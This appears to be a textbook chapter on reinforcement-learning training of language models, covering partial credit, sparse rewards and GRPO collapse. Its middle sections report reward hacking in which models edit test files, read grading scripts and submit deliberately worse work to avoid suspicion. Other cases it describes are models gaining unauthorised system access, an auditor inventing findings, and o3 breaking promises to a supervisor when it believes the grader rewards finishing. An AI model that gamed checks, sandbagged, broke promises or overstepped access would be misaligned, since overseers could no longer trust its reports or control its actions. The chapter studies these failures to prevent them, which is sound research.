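A reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else is often the most faithful description of a task and the hardest to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that designers usually replace it with a denser reward found by ad hoc trial and error. Partial credit is the mildest such replacement because it only grades how close a failure came to success. It is most useful when a model almost never succeeds but its failures differ in quality. A group of answers that would all have scored zero then gets unequal rewards, and the model can learn from the differences.

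Partial credit works best when it is the same measure people will use to judge the result. Verma gives the example of drawing a box around an object in a picture. The usual score is the area where the drawn box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A higher score means a better box, and only the true box scores 1.

Word overlap, known as the F1 score, is less safe. It is the harmonic mean of two fractions, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. Suppose the agent has narrowed a question to two equally likely one-word answers. If it picks one, its expected score is 0.5. If it writes both, half its words are right and the reference is fully covered, so it scores 0.67 every time. An exact-match test would give the double answer zero. When Verma switched from exact matching to F1 and made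 two changes to GRPO, the search agent stopped collapsing and its scores rose somewhat. But it still answered from memory when it should have searched, and raised its F1 mostly by guessing better.

Keeping partial credit below the reward for full success is not enough when success is unlikely, though many designers assume it is. For example, one approach to a coding problem might always produce a half-working program worth 0.5, while another solves the problem 30% of the time for a reward of 1 and otherwise receives nothing. The expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.3, so training moves the policy towards the program that never fully works. If the half-working program received 0.2 instead, training would favour the approach that sometimes solves the problem. But the highest safe value for partial credit depends on how often the model succeeds, and success is rare at the start of training, when partial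 credit is most useful. A designer can start with generous partial credit and reduce it as complete solutions become more common, provided that the policy still samples the approach that produces them.

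## Shortcuts in coding and agent training

Verma's search agent could raise its score only through its queries and answers. A coding agent has more ways to raise its score, because it usually gets a folder of files and a command line. A program then runs tests on its work at the end. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts lists, and the tests try it on three lists. A function that returns three stored results would pass. Testing on fifty random lists would catch that function, but an agent might also edit the test file, or find the expected results on disk and copy them. Better tests don't prevent this, because the agent is changing or reading the files used to compute its reward.

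A test at the end also doesn't measure what the agent did along the way. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a sandbox whose scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Such a scorer rewards completion whether or not a person would approve.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, collects examples of such shortcuts reported by several laboratories. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks with unit tests as the reward, and both learned to modify the test files. Intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 often searched for and read the grading script, in up to a third of samples on some evaluations. The evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos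 Preview describes a model that obtained the correct labels without authorisation, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured evaluation gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents happened during evaluations rather than training, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after such incidents.

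### How a rare shortcut spreads

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates. However, large batches make even rare behaviours likely to appear. If the policy uses a shortcut once in 1,000 rollouts, a batch of 64 problems with 16 attempts each has a 64% chance of containing it.

The advantage GRPO gives the shortcut depends on the other 15 attempts at the same problem. It is +3.87 if all of them fail, +1 if seven pass, and zero if all pass. The shortcut therefore gets a positive advantage except on problems the policy already solves reliably, and the advantage is largest on problems the policy cannot solve. A problem with a broken test that no honest solution can pass is especially harmful, because only shortcuts earn a reward on it.

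The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by Reflection AI, gives an equation for how a behaviour's share of rollouts changes under GRPO. Each batch adds $\kappa\eta\,p\,\bar A$ to the behaviour's log-weight, where $p$ is its share of rollouts, $\bar A$ is its average advantage and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training set-up. Let $g$ be how much more reward the rollouts with the behaviour earn than those without it, measured in standard deviations within a group. Advantages average zero, so the average is $g(1-p)$ for rollouts with the behaviour and $-gp$ for the rest. The change in the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the difference between the two changes in log-weight:

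$$\kappa\eta\,p\,g(1-p) - \kappa\eta\,(1-p)(-gp) = 2\kappa\eta\,g\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose a shortcut always passes the tests, and other attempts pass 20% of the time. While the shortcut is rare, the standard deviation is 0.4, so $g = 0.8/0.4 = 2$. Keeping $g$ at 2 for simplicity and setting $\kappa\eta$ to 0.25, each update adds $p(1-p)$ to the log-odds. Starting from a share of 1%, the shortcut spreads as follows:

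| Share of rollouts using the shortcut | Updates so far | Rollouts that pass | Rollouts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 21% | 20% |
| 2% | 52 | 22% | 20% |
| 5% | 84 | 24% | 19% |
| 10% | 96 | 28% | 18% |
| 50% | 110 | 60% | 10% |
| 90% | 123 | 92% | 2% |

The shortcut, which starts in 1% of rollouts, takes 96 updates to reach 10% and only 27 more to reach 90%. After 50 updates, it appears in about 2% of rollouts, which an engineer could easily dismiss. The later jump looks like a breakthrough in ability on the reward curve. If the shortcut starts at 0.1% instead, it takes about 1,016 updates to reach 50%, compared with 110, so making a shortcut rarer before training can delay it for a long time.

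The example assumes that honest attempts never improve. If their pass rate rose to 90%, $g$ for a rare shortcut would fall from 2 to 0.33, and the shortcut would spread about six times more slowly. A run can therefore end in shortcuts or real solutions depending on which grows faster early on. The equation also treats growth as smooth, although luck matters a great deal while the shortcut appears in only a few rollouts.

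Reflection fitted $\kappa\eta$ on one run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for the simpler method of looking at the best reward among several attempts before training. The behaviour equation also correctly forecast whether certain bad habits would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and Reflection used such forecasts to suppress formulaic answers and needless formatting. The forecasts are less useful for very rare shortcuts, because Reflection measures a shortcut's starting share on a few dozen groups of answers. Forty groups of 16 answers would miss a one-in-a-thousand shortcut about half the time.

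*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a related result for a desirable behaviour, changing approach after one's own failures. Under GRPO, the model kept its old habits unless enough groups contained a success. Past that threshold, it learned the new behaviour and applied it under other rules too. To reach the threshold, the paper suggests using a larger training budget, repeating problems, and continuing a run instead of restarting it. The same measures would presumably also help a model learn a rare shortcut.

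A positive $g$ forecasts that a trait will spread but doesn't explain why, because the trait may not cause any reward and may simply tend to occur in rollouts that succeed for another reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team reports verifying it empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework is meant to identify the pressure behind a misaligned trait so that developers can remove the cause, and to replace mostly qualitative arguments about training.

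### Repairing the reward

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the shortcut. To train Beam to follow instructions about length or format, Reflection wrote a small program to check each instruction. When the reward depended only on these programs, the model learned to circumvent the user's request. For instance, a program that checks only for a maximum of 50 words would accept a reply that doesn't address the question. Reflection therefore added a language-model judge to check that the answer addressed the request, and gave a reward only if both checks passed.

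A policy can also learn to exploit the judge that scores its answers. To teach Beam to admit ignorance, Reflection first used five levels of reward, with confident correct answers at the top and hedged correct answers just below. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, which the policy learned to exploit. Reflection then simplified the reward to 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer, so that answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model has a better than even chance of being right. It also told the judge to penalise empty answers and lists of several answers, and to count hedged answers as declining.

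Rosu and Wang (2026) had similar trouble in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by whether it found the behaviour they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but they also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. When such models made up half the training, the auditor scored 72.7 on their measure of audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 on avoiding false alarms.

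Another approach lets the model learn the shortcut but confines what it learns to parameters that developers can delete. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called GRAFT. When a rollout contains a detected shortcut, GRAFT updates only a designated set of parameters, called an adapter, which the team removes after training. In experiments, this could prevent even undetected shortcuts while the model still learned the intended task. So far, the team has tested GRAFT only on small models with simple detectors.

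### What the model learns about its grader

A model that learns to skip difficult tests may have picked up a narrow habit, or a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues call the general tendency *reward-seeking*, and define it as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Ordinary evaluations can't detect it, because a reward-seeking model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards that behaviour.

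The team's solution is to change the model's beliefs. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions. If $R$ is how often the model writes comprehensions, the measure is

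$$R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each party prefers, so they contain no examples of model behaviour to imitate. They must set the grader against another party because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models often inferred that other parties shared its preference. A shift in behaviour could then have been an attempt to please any of them.

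To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four evaluations. The researchers think that model's training was too weak, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

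They then tested four intermediate checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties, in both directions. The fourth party, a fictional EU law, was a control. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gaps in favour of the grader grew during training, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, all the gaps should have grown.

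The most striking result concerns honesty. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish the job without it. The documents state either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table also includes the two test-editing models from Redwood Research, for which the team measured the preference for comprehensions:

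| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| o3, promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% (early checkpoint) | 87% (late checkpoint) |
| o3, promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | 24% (early checkpoint) | 9% (late checkpoint) |
| gpt-oss-120b, average gap in favour of the grader | 33 points (original model) | 86 points (after learning to edit tests) |
| Kimi K2.5, average gap in favour of the grader | 2 points (original model) | 15 points (after learning to edit tests) |

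At the early checkpoint, believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task doubled the odds that the model would break its promise. At the late checkpoint, it multiplied them by 68. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before seeing any documents, so the difference came from the documents favouring honesty, which made it far less dishonest, and not from those favouring finishing the task. The model's good behaviour still seems to depend on expecting a reward for it, which is a problem for anyone relying on that behaviour.

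The results for the test-editing models are important because the documents never mention editing tests. A narrow habit of changing test files would not explain why a model writes comprehensions when it believes a grader favors them. The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, but the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to another company's model.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was small and uncertain in the evaluation closest to real agent work, which was based on exercises from the Aider coding benchmark. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and the fine-tuning extensively before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents had little effect on it.

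### Character or habit?

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, is the best-known evidence that shortcuts can change a model's behaviour beyond the tasks where it learned them. Højmark and colleagues cite it for the finding that training on overt reward shortcuts increases misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Hu and colleagues link it to the sabotage of research. Sabotage goes further than a preference for the grader's coding style because it need not earn the model any reward.

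The study is also one of several to examine *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. The model may still take the shortcut just as often, but doing so no longer goes against its instructions, so training is less likely to reinforce a disregard for what people want. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as only partial, citing later work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common interventions can hide the misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

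One theoretical argument that training can change a model's character is that reward selects for behaviour, whatever the motive behind it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward-model score. Any pattern of reasoning that leads to high-scoring behaviour gains influence, but the result also depends on how likely each pattern was before training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural outcome because it is a simple goal that needs no extra steps of reasoning, but the same argument makes several related motives plausible too.

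*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it starts out very rare. Reflection's equation illustrates why. Suppose a shortcut that works in only one environment starts at 1% of rollouts, and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards starts at 0.1% but works in every environment. With the numbers used earlier, the shortcut needs about 110 updates in its own environment to reach half of rollouts, and the general habit needs about 1,016 updates in any environment. If training uses only the shortcut's environment, the shortcut reaches half of rollouts first. If training is divided equally among 20 environments, the shortcut needs about 2,200 updates in total, so the general habit gets there first. This calculation assumes, unrealistically, that the general habit transfers perfectly between environments and that the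 two don't compete.

A policy can learn actions that earn reward without representing the grader at all, which supports explaining shortcuts as habits. Habits can also spread from one kind of task to another without any change of motive or character. Reflection trained Beam on tasks where the agent had to ask a simulated user for missing information, and Beam then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Penalties for unnecessary questions reduced this behavior. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given type of situation, since a model may think about graders in coding tasks but not in casual chat.

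Reinforcement learning may also be responsible for fewer of a model's traits than this debate suggests. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, trace many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. In some cases, deleting the examples that seemed responsible for a trait didn't remove it, but having a different model write the answers did. So if developers use a model that learned shortcuts to write examples for its successor, the successor may learn those shortcuts even if they filter out the visible cases.

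Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that depends on context. It says that Anthropic's training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Based also on other evidence, including tests of the finished models, it says severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely.

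The evidence best supports an intermediate position. Learning to edit tests changed how gpt-oss-120b behaved on unrelated tasks, so a narrow habit can't fully explain the results. But Højmark and colleagues measured this in coding tasks, where a model has good reason to expect a grader, so their results don't establish that the same model would behave differently in a setting with no sign of one.

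The right remedy depends on whether a shortcut is a habit or a result of the model seeking reward. If it is a habit, developers can fix the test and continue training until the shortcut no longer earns reward. If the model is reward-seeking, the fix may only teach it that this grader has changed. More varied training tasks, the usual remedy for a narrow habit, may not help either, because a reward-seeking model that predicts its graders correctly earns full reward on all of them. Puria (2026), in the forum post *Puria's Shortform*, recommends asking whether each change to training targets a model's actions or its motivations, and warns that the effects on motivations are hard to predict.

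## Why sparse rewards stall or collapse training

A reward without shortcuts can still fail to train a model if almost no rollout earns it. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and writes $G$ answers, the chance that all their rewards are equal, which makes every advantage in GRPO zero, is

$$P(\text{all equal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Chance of solving the prompt | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
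|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

A prompt that the policy solves 99% of the time is as likely to produce no update as one that it solves 1% of the time. When a group of eight answers contains one success, the right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. At $p$ = 1%, training on a prompt produces one strong update in about every 13 groups and no update from the others.

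A model that usually fails on a problem can still solve it occasionally. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports a base model that solved 28% of the problems in the AMC23 mathematics benchmark on a single attempt, but all of them at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO raised the single-attempt rate to 74%, but the 256-attempt rate fell to 97.5%, meaning that the model no longer solved one of the 40 problems in any of its attempts. Other problems are too hard for the model from the start. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that GRPO cannot learn from a problem on which even hundreds of attempts fail, so training does not raise the limit of what the model can solve.

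### Why more samples don't solve the problem

A larger group is less likely to be empty, meaning that its rewards are all equal, but it does much less for the average update. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound on the gradient that holds even with unlimited samples:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \;\le\; 6L\gamma\cdot \mathrm{std}(r)^{2/3}$$

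Here $V(x)$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the last factor is their standard deviation over all the answers the policy might write. If nearly all likely answers earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is low.

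A bound of this kind follows from the form of the policy gradient. With $V$ as the baseline, the gradient is the average of $(r - V)\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)$. The average size of $r - V$ is at most the standard deviation of $r$, and the length of $\nabla\log\pi$ is at most $\sqrt2\,L\gamma$. The gradient's length is therefore at most $\sqrt2\,L\gamma\cdot\mathrm{std}(r)$, which is tighter than the theorem's bound.

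For PPO, the bound has an extra term that grows as the policy moves away from the version that generated the samples. This term is zero at the start of each round, so PPO begins every round with the same tiny gradient.

With a right-or-wrong reward, the size of the update can be calculated. Let $g_+$ be the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over right answers and $g_-$ the average over wrong ones. The gradient of the expected reward is then $p(1-p)(g_+ - g_-)$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show that this changes the factor in front to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Their formula describes very large groups. In smaller ones the average factor is lower, because many groups are empty:

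| | 8 answers | 64 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, $p$ = 50% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GRPO, $p$ = 1% | 0.026 | 0.067 | 0.099 |
| Without dividing by the standard deviation, $p$ = 1% | 0.0087 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 |

At $p$ = 1%, sampling eight times as many answers makes GRPO's average update 2.6 times as large. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its average update hardly grows, and the extra answers only make it less noisy. Supervised training avoids this problem because it increases $\log p$ instead of $p$. Since $\nabla\log p = \nabla p / p$, its gradient at $p$ = 1% is 100 times as large as the gradient of $p$.

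Razin and colleagues confirmed this in experiments without sampling. They trained small classifiers on images and sentence pairs, with few enough possible outputs to calculate the exact gradient. Pretraining taught each network to spread its probability over several labels per example. For some examples, the label that later earned the reward was not among them. Reinforcement learning failed to learn those examples in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients, while supervised training learned them quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning needs time proportional to at least $1/\mathrm{std}^2$, and supervised training at most $\log(1/\mathrm{std})$. At a standard deviation of 0.001, these bounds are 1,000,000 and about 7, ignoring constants.

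### The GRUE experiments

Razin and colleagues tested whether this matters for language by running PPO on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward that barely varied between answers. One was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so its likely outputs all scored about equally badly.

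PPO changed the reward least on prompts whose rewards initially varied little. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the change in its reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised training. On film reviews, where most prompts with little variation already had high rewards, the correlation was 0.72 for both.

The team then tried the usual ways to get a stuck run moving:

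| Training on NarrativeQA | Average reward on the training set |
|---|---|
| PPO with default settings | 0.101 |
| PPO, best of three higher learning rates | 0.053 |
| PPO, best of three higher temperatures | 0.077 |
| PPO, best of three entropy bonuses | 0.080 |
| Supervised training, then PPO | 0.537 |

A higher learning rate enlarges every prompt's update, so the stuck prompts still contribute next to nothing. A higher temperature or an entropy bonus (a reward for spreading probability over more tokens) produces different answers, but hardly any of the new ones are better.

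The supervised stage could be very short. With 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual training steps, the final reward after PPO was 96% of what a full supervised stage achieved. Supervised training did not account for all of the improvement, because PPO itself raised the reward 5 to 18 times as much after a supervised stage as without one. The 1% figure probably won't hold for harder tasks. These models mainly needed to learn that they should answer the question, which a few examples can show, but a few examples are less likely to teach a model to repair software.

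### How often groups are empty

Recent measurements suggest that GRPO runs routinely spend a large share of their samples on empty groups:

| Run | Group size | Empty groups |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (Yu and colleagues) | 8 | 59% of training steps |
| 200 Python problems from MBPP (Singh and colleagues) | 4 | 74% of groups |
| 500 MATH problems, models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (He and colleagues) | 8 | 28–45% of groups |

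Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged the first run over 16,882 steps in *EP-GRPO*. The share of groups that were either all right or all wrong rose from 54% early in training to 62% near the end. Some of the rise may come from all-right groups, on prompts that the model had mastered.

In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the Python problems, and 83% of its answers earned no reward. If every problem had been equally hard, a 17% success rate would have left only 48% of the groups empty. In fact 74% were empty, because success rates differ between problems and change during training. An average pass rate therefore understates the waste, which engineers can measure directly by counting empty groups. The run also spent about 600 steps with almost no reward before the model began to learn, so a flat reward curve does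 not always mean that a model will never learn.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, propose using the share of empty groups as an early warning. Across 245 combinations of model, difficulty and group size, the share in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. On average, final accuracy was 3 points lower for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share. But larger models have fewer empty groups and also score higher for other reasons, so the correlation doesn't show that filling the empty groups would raise accuracy. The share is still useful for spotting a bad set-up.

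### From stall to collapse

If every reward is zero and the objective contains nothing else, GRPO's gradient is exactly zero and the model doesn't change. A collapse therefore requires another source of gradient, and most training set-ups contain several. A KL penalty is the mildest, since it only pulls the policy back towards the reference model. An entropy bonus, with no reward to oppose it, keeps making the policy more random. In PPO, a critic that wrongly predicts a rise or fall in the reward produces non-zero advantages even when no answer earns a reward. A format or length term determines the gradient in groups where every answer is wrong.

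Methods meant to encourage exploration can damage training for this reason. *POPE*, a 2026 paper on hard reasoning problems, finds that entropy bonuses and looser clipping often destabilise training, while models solve about as many problems as before. Both changes raised entropy to very high values, according to *POPE Learning to Reason on Hard Problems via Privileged On Policy Exploration*, a reader's notes on the paper.

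In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model to find a path through a star-shaped graph from the centre to a given tip. One method they tested rewards at least one success among several attempts, to encourage the model to try different approaches. The less likely success is, the more strongly this method lowers the probability of failed answers. On a graph with five branches of five nodes each, the model learned the task with Dr. GRPO, but with the other method it repeated the same characters at ever greater length while its success rate stayed at zero. A stronger KL penalty at the start of training prevented the repetition, but the model still didn't learn the task.

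Penalizing wrong answers gives the model very little information about how to produce right ones. Let $p$ be the probability of a right answer, and let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the averages of $\nabla\log\pi$ over right and wrong answers. The average over all answers is zero, so $g_- = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,g_+$. Making wrong answers less likely therefore helps right ones on average, but at $p$ = 1% the effect is only about a hundredth as large as that of reinforcing a right answer directly. At $p = 0$ this effect vanishes, and each update moves the model in a random direction.

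Rare rewards can also do damage, because each one has a large effect on the policy. If the policy solves 0.1% of its prompts and the answer check wrongly accepts 0.5% of failed attempts, 83% of the rewarded answers are wrong. In groups of 16, most of these wrong answers are the only rewarded answer in their group, so they get the largest possible advantage. The optimiser can magnify this effect. Adam, the usual choice, divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If the first non-zero gradient comes after 600 updates with zero gradient, Adam's default settings let that one batch move a parameter about as far as 20 updates with a steady gradient would.

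Rewards that carry no information can still change a model substantially. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes an experiment where uninformative rewards raised the share of Qwen 2.5's answers that used code reasoning from about 65% to over 90%. Random rewards produce random advantages, and the resulting drift happened to favour this useful behaviour. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), which studies artificial sequence tasks, finds that random rewards on a broad range of prompts increase entropy and destroy abilities.

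Models with little pretraining are especially fragile. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes four runs that started from a randomly initialised model. After several passes of ordinary next-word training, the experimenters alternated that training with a game that rewarded useful summaries. The reward never rose, and the models soon began writing nonsense.

### A collapse on SWE-bench

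Verma saw the most abrupt collapse in the book's experiments after moving from the search agent to SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public software projects. A 14-billion-parameter model worked on about 280 of these bugs by issuing commands in a sealed sandbox. It received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed at the end and 0 otherwise. Verma used plain GRPO and updated all the model's weights, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

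Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and the outputs shrank to about four tokens. The job kept running without an error. The reward had climbed at first, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run was going well.

Verma says that nearly every group contained only failures, and that the model began producing a short, safe output because it couldn't reach a reward. The first claim is plausible for a model of this size, but the second doesn't follow from the set-up. A group of failures produces no gradient when the objective has no other terms. A four-token output that repairs nothing earns 0, the same as a long failed attempt, so the reward did not favour the short output.

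The change in the model must have come from the few groups with unequal rewards or from a software fault. The early climb in reward shows that some groups contained successes. With only 280 bugs, the model would also have trained repeatedly on the same few solvable ones. Some tests may also have passed without any repair, in which case a four-token output would have earned the full reward. Running the tests on the unmodified code would reveal this, and is worth doing before any training run of this kind.

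Verma then spent five more versions stabilising the training:

| Version | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | KL penalty and a method for controlling entropy | survived, with oscillating entropy |
| 3 | stronger versions of both, different learning rate | stable entropy, falling reward |
| 4 | different averaging of the loss, extra rewards for activity | first stable reward, early overfitting |
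| 5 | more bugs, constant learning rate | collapsed at steps 18–22 |
| 6 | lower and declining learning rate, stronger entropy control, at most 10 turns | stable for 146 steps, no learning |

Verma describes this as changing one thing at a time, but most versions changed several things, so the table can't show which change mattered. It does suggest that the policy needed some restraint, and it clearly shows that stability was not enough. When Verma stopped the sixth version, only about 5% of rollouts passed any test.

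The model earned the extra rewards by running commands, producing output and changing files. These rewards removed the groups in which every reward was zero, but they didn't distinguish a repair from pointless activity. Verma concludes that the model learned to look busy. But the average reward fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end, so the model did not get better at earning even the extra rewards.

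Verma's runs don't show that reinforcement learning fails on software repair in general, because a model that already fixed a fifth of the bugs would produce both a success and a failure in 83% of its groups of eight attempts.

### Making better use of rare successes

The remedies for empty groups differ in what they cost, and in whether they can help with a prompt that the model never solves:

| Remedy | Main cost | Can it help if the model never succeeds? |
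|---|---|---|
| Resampling until a group is mixed | more sampling, in proportion to the empty groups | no |
| Choosing prompts of middling difficulty | a way to predict difficulty | no |
| Virtual reward samples | almost nothing | no |
| Supervised warm-up | demonstrations | yes |
| Hints from known solutions | worked solutions | yes |
| Easier versions of the task | finding versions that need the same skill | sometimes |
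| Textual feedback | a second model and a second attempt | only if revised answers succeed |
| Distillation | running a stronger model throughout training | yes, if the stronger model succeeds |

Resampling is the most direct remedy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards empty groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full, a method called *dynamic sampling*. If a share $e$ of groups is empty, filling a batch takes $1/(1-e)$ times as much sampling. This is 2.4 times as much when 59% of groups are empty and 3.8 times as much when 74% are. For prompts that the model solves 1% of the time, it is 13 times as much with groups of eight.

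Some systems limit this overhead. *Neos* (2026), which trains models to combine searching with reasoning about images, works on twice as many questions as it needs for an update. If all the answers to a question get the same result, it samples up to 50% more answers before postponing the question. It starts the update as soon as it has enough groups with mixed results. *SWE-MILE* (2026) returns software tasks with empty groups to the pool, and gives difficult tasks two sampling attempts and easy ones one.

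Resampling keeps every update useful, but it also shifts training towards prompts that the model already solves sometimes, while the others accumulate unused. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that leaving these prompts out reduces the variety of the training data. It adjusts the sampling temperature for each prompt according to that prompt's history, which improved results in mathematics. This need not contradict the failure of higher temperatures on NarrativeQA, because a model that nearly always solves a problem needs only a little more randomness to produce a few failures, whereas a model that never solves it has to find a new kind of answer.

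Predicting difficulty avoids generating the wasted answers. Mahrooghi and colleagues train a small network alongside the policy to predict, from the text of a question, how much the rewards will vary. Their method then usually picks the candidate question with the highest prediction, and sometimes a random one. On OpenMathReasoning, a set of over 3 million problems, this raised accuracy by 2.7 to 4.3 points over GRPO for five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. It reached GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer steps.

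The comparison is fair to GRPO, which used all eight GPUs for training while the new method used one of its eight for the predictor. However, the details of the selection evidently matter, since an earlier method that predicts the success rate and picks questions near a target did not reach GRPO's final accuracy on four of the five models.

If a program selects only prompts with middling success rates, it can't detect when a hard prompt has become solvable. *SPO++* (2026) gives each prompt a sampling weight of $\sqrt{v(1-v)} + 0.05$, where $v$ is its estimated success rate. A prompt with an estimate of zero still gets a weight of 0.05, an eleventh of the maximum, so the program occasionally samples it again.

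Virtual reward samples need the least compute of the remedies but are the hardest to justify. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, He et al. add invented rewards before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. With six invented rewards and eight wrong answers, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.73. If all eight are right, each gets +0.73. The invented rewards have no text attached, so they add no information about how to solve the problem. In a group of failures, they push down every answer equally, which is the problem shown in the earlier calculation.

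They nevertheless did best in a comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on 500 problems:

| | MATH | GSM8K | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.8% | 86.3% | – |
| GRPO | 65.0% | 65.3% | 1.0 |
| Dropping empty groups | 67.1% | 66.2% | 1.0 |
| Dynamic sampling | 68.3% | 65.8% | 1.8 |
| Virtual reward samples | 74.1% | 69.7% | 1.0 |

Every version of the training lowered the model's score by at least 16 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems it could mostly solve beforehand. Something in the set-up was harming the model, and virtual samples may have worked by reducing that harm. These results are weak evidence for the method until someone repeats the comparison with a GRPO baseline that doesn't make the model worse. The measured overhead of dynamic sampling is more reliable because it agrees with the formula. About 46% of the samples went unused, which implies generating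 1.8 samples for each one used.

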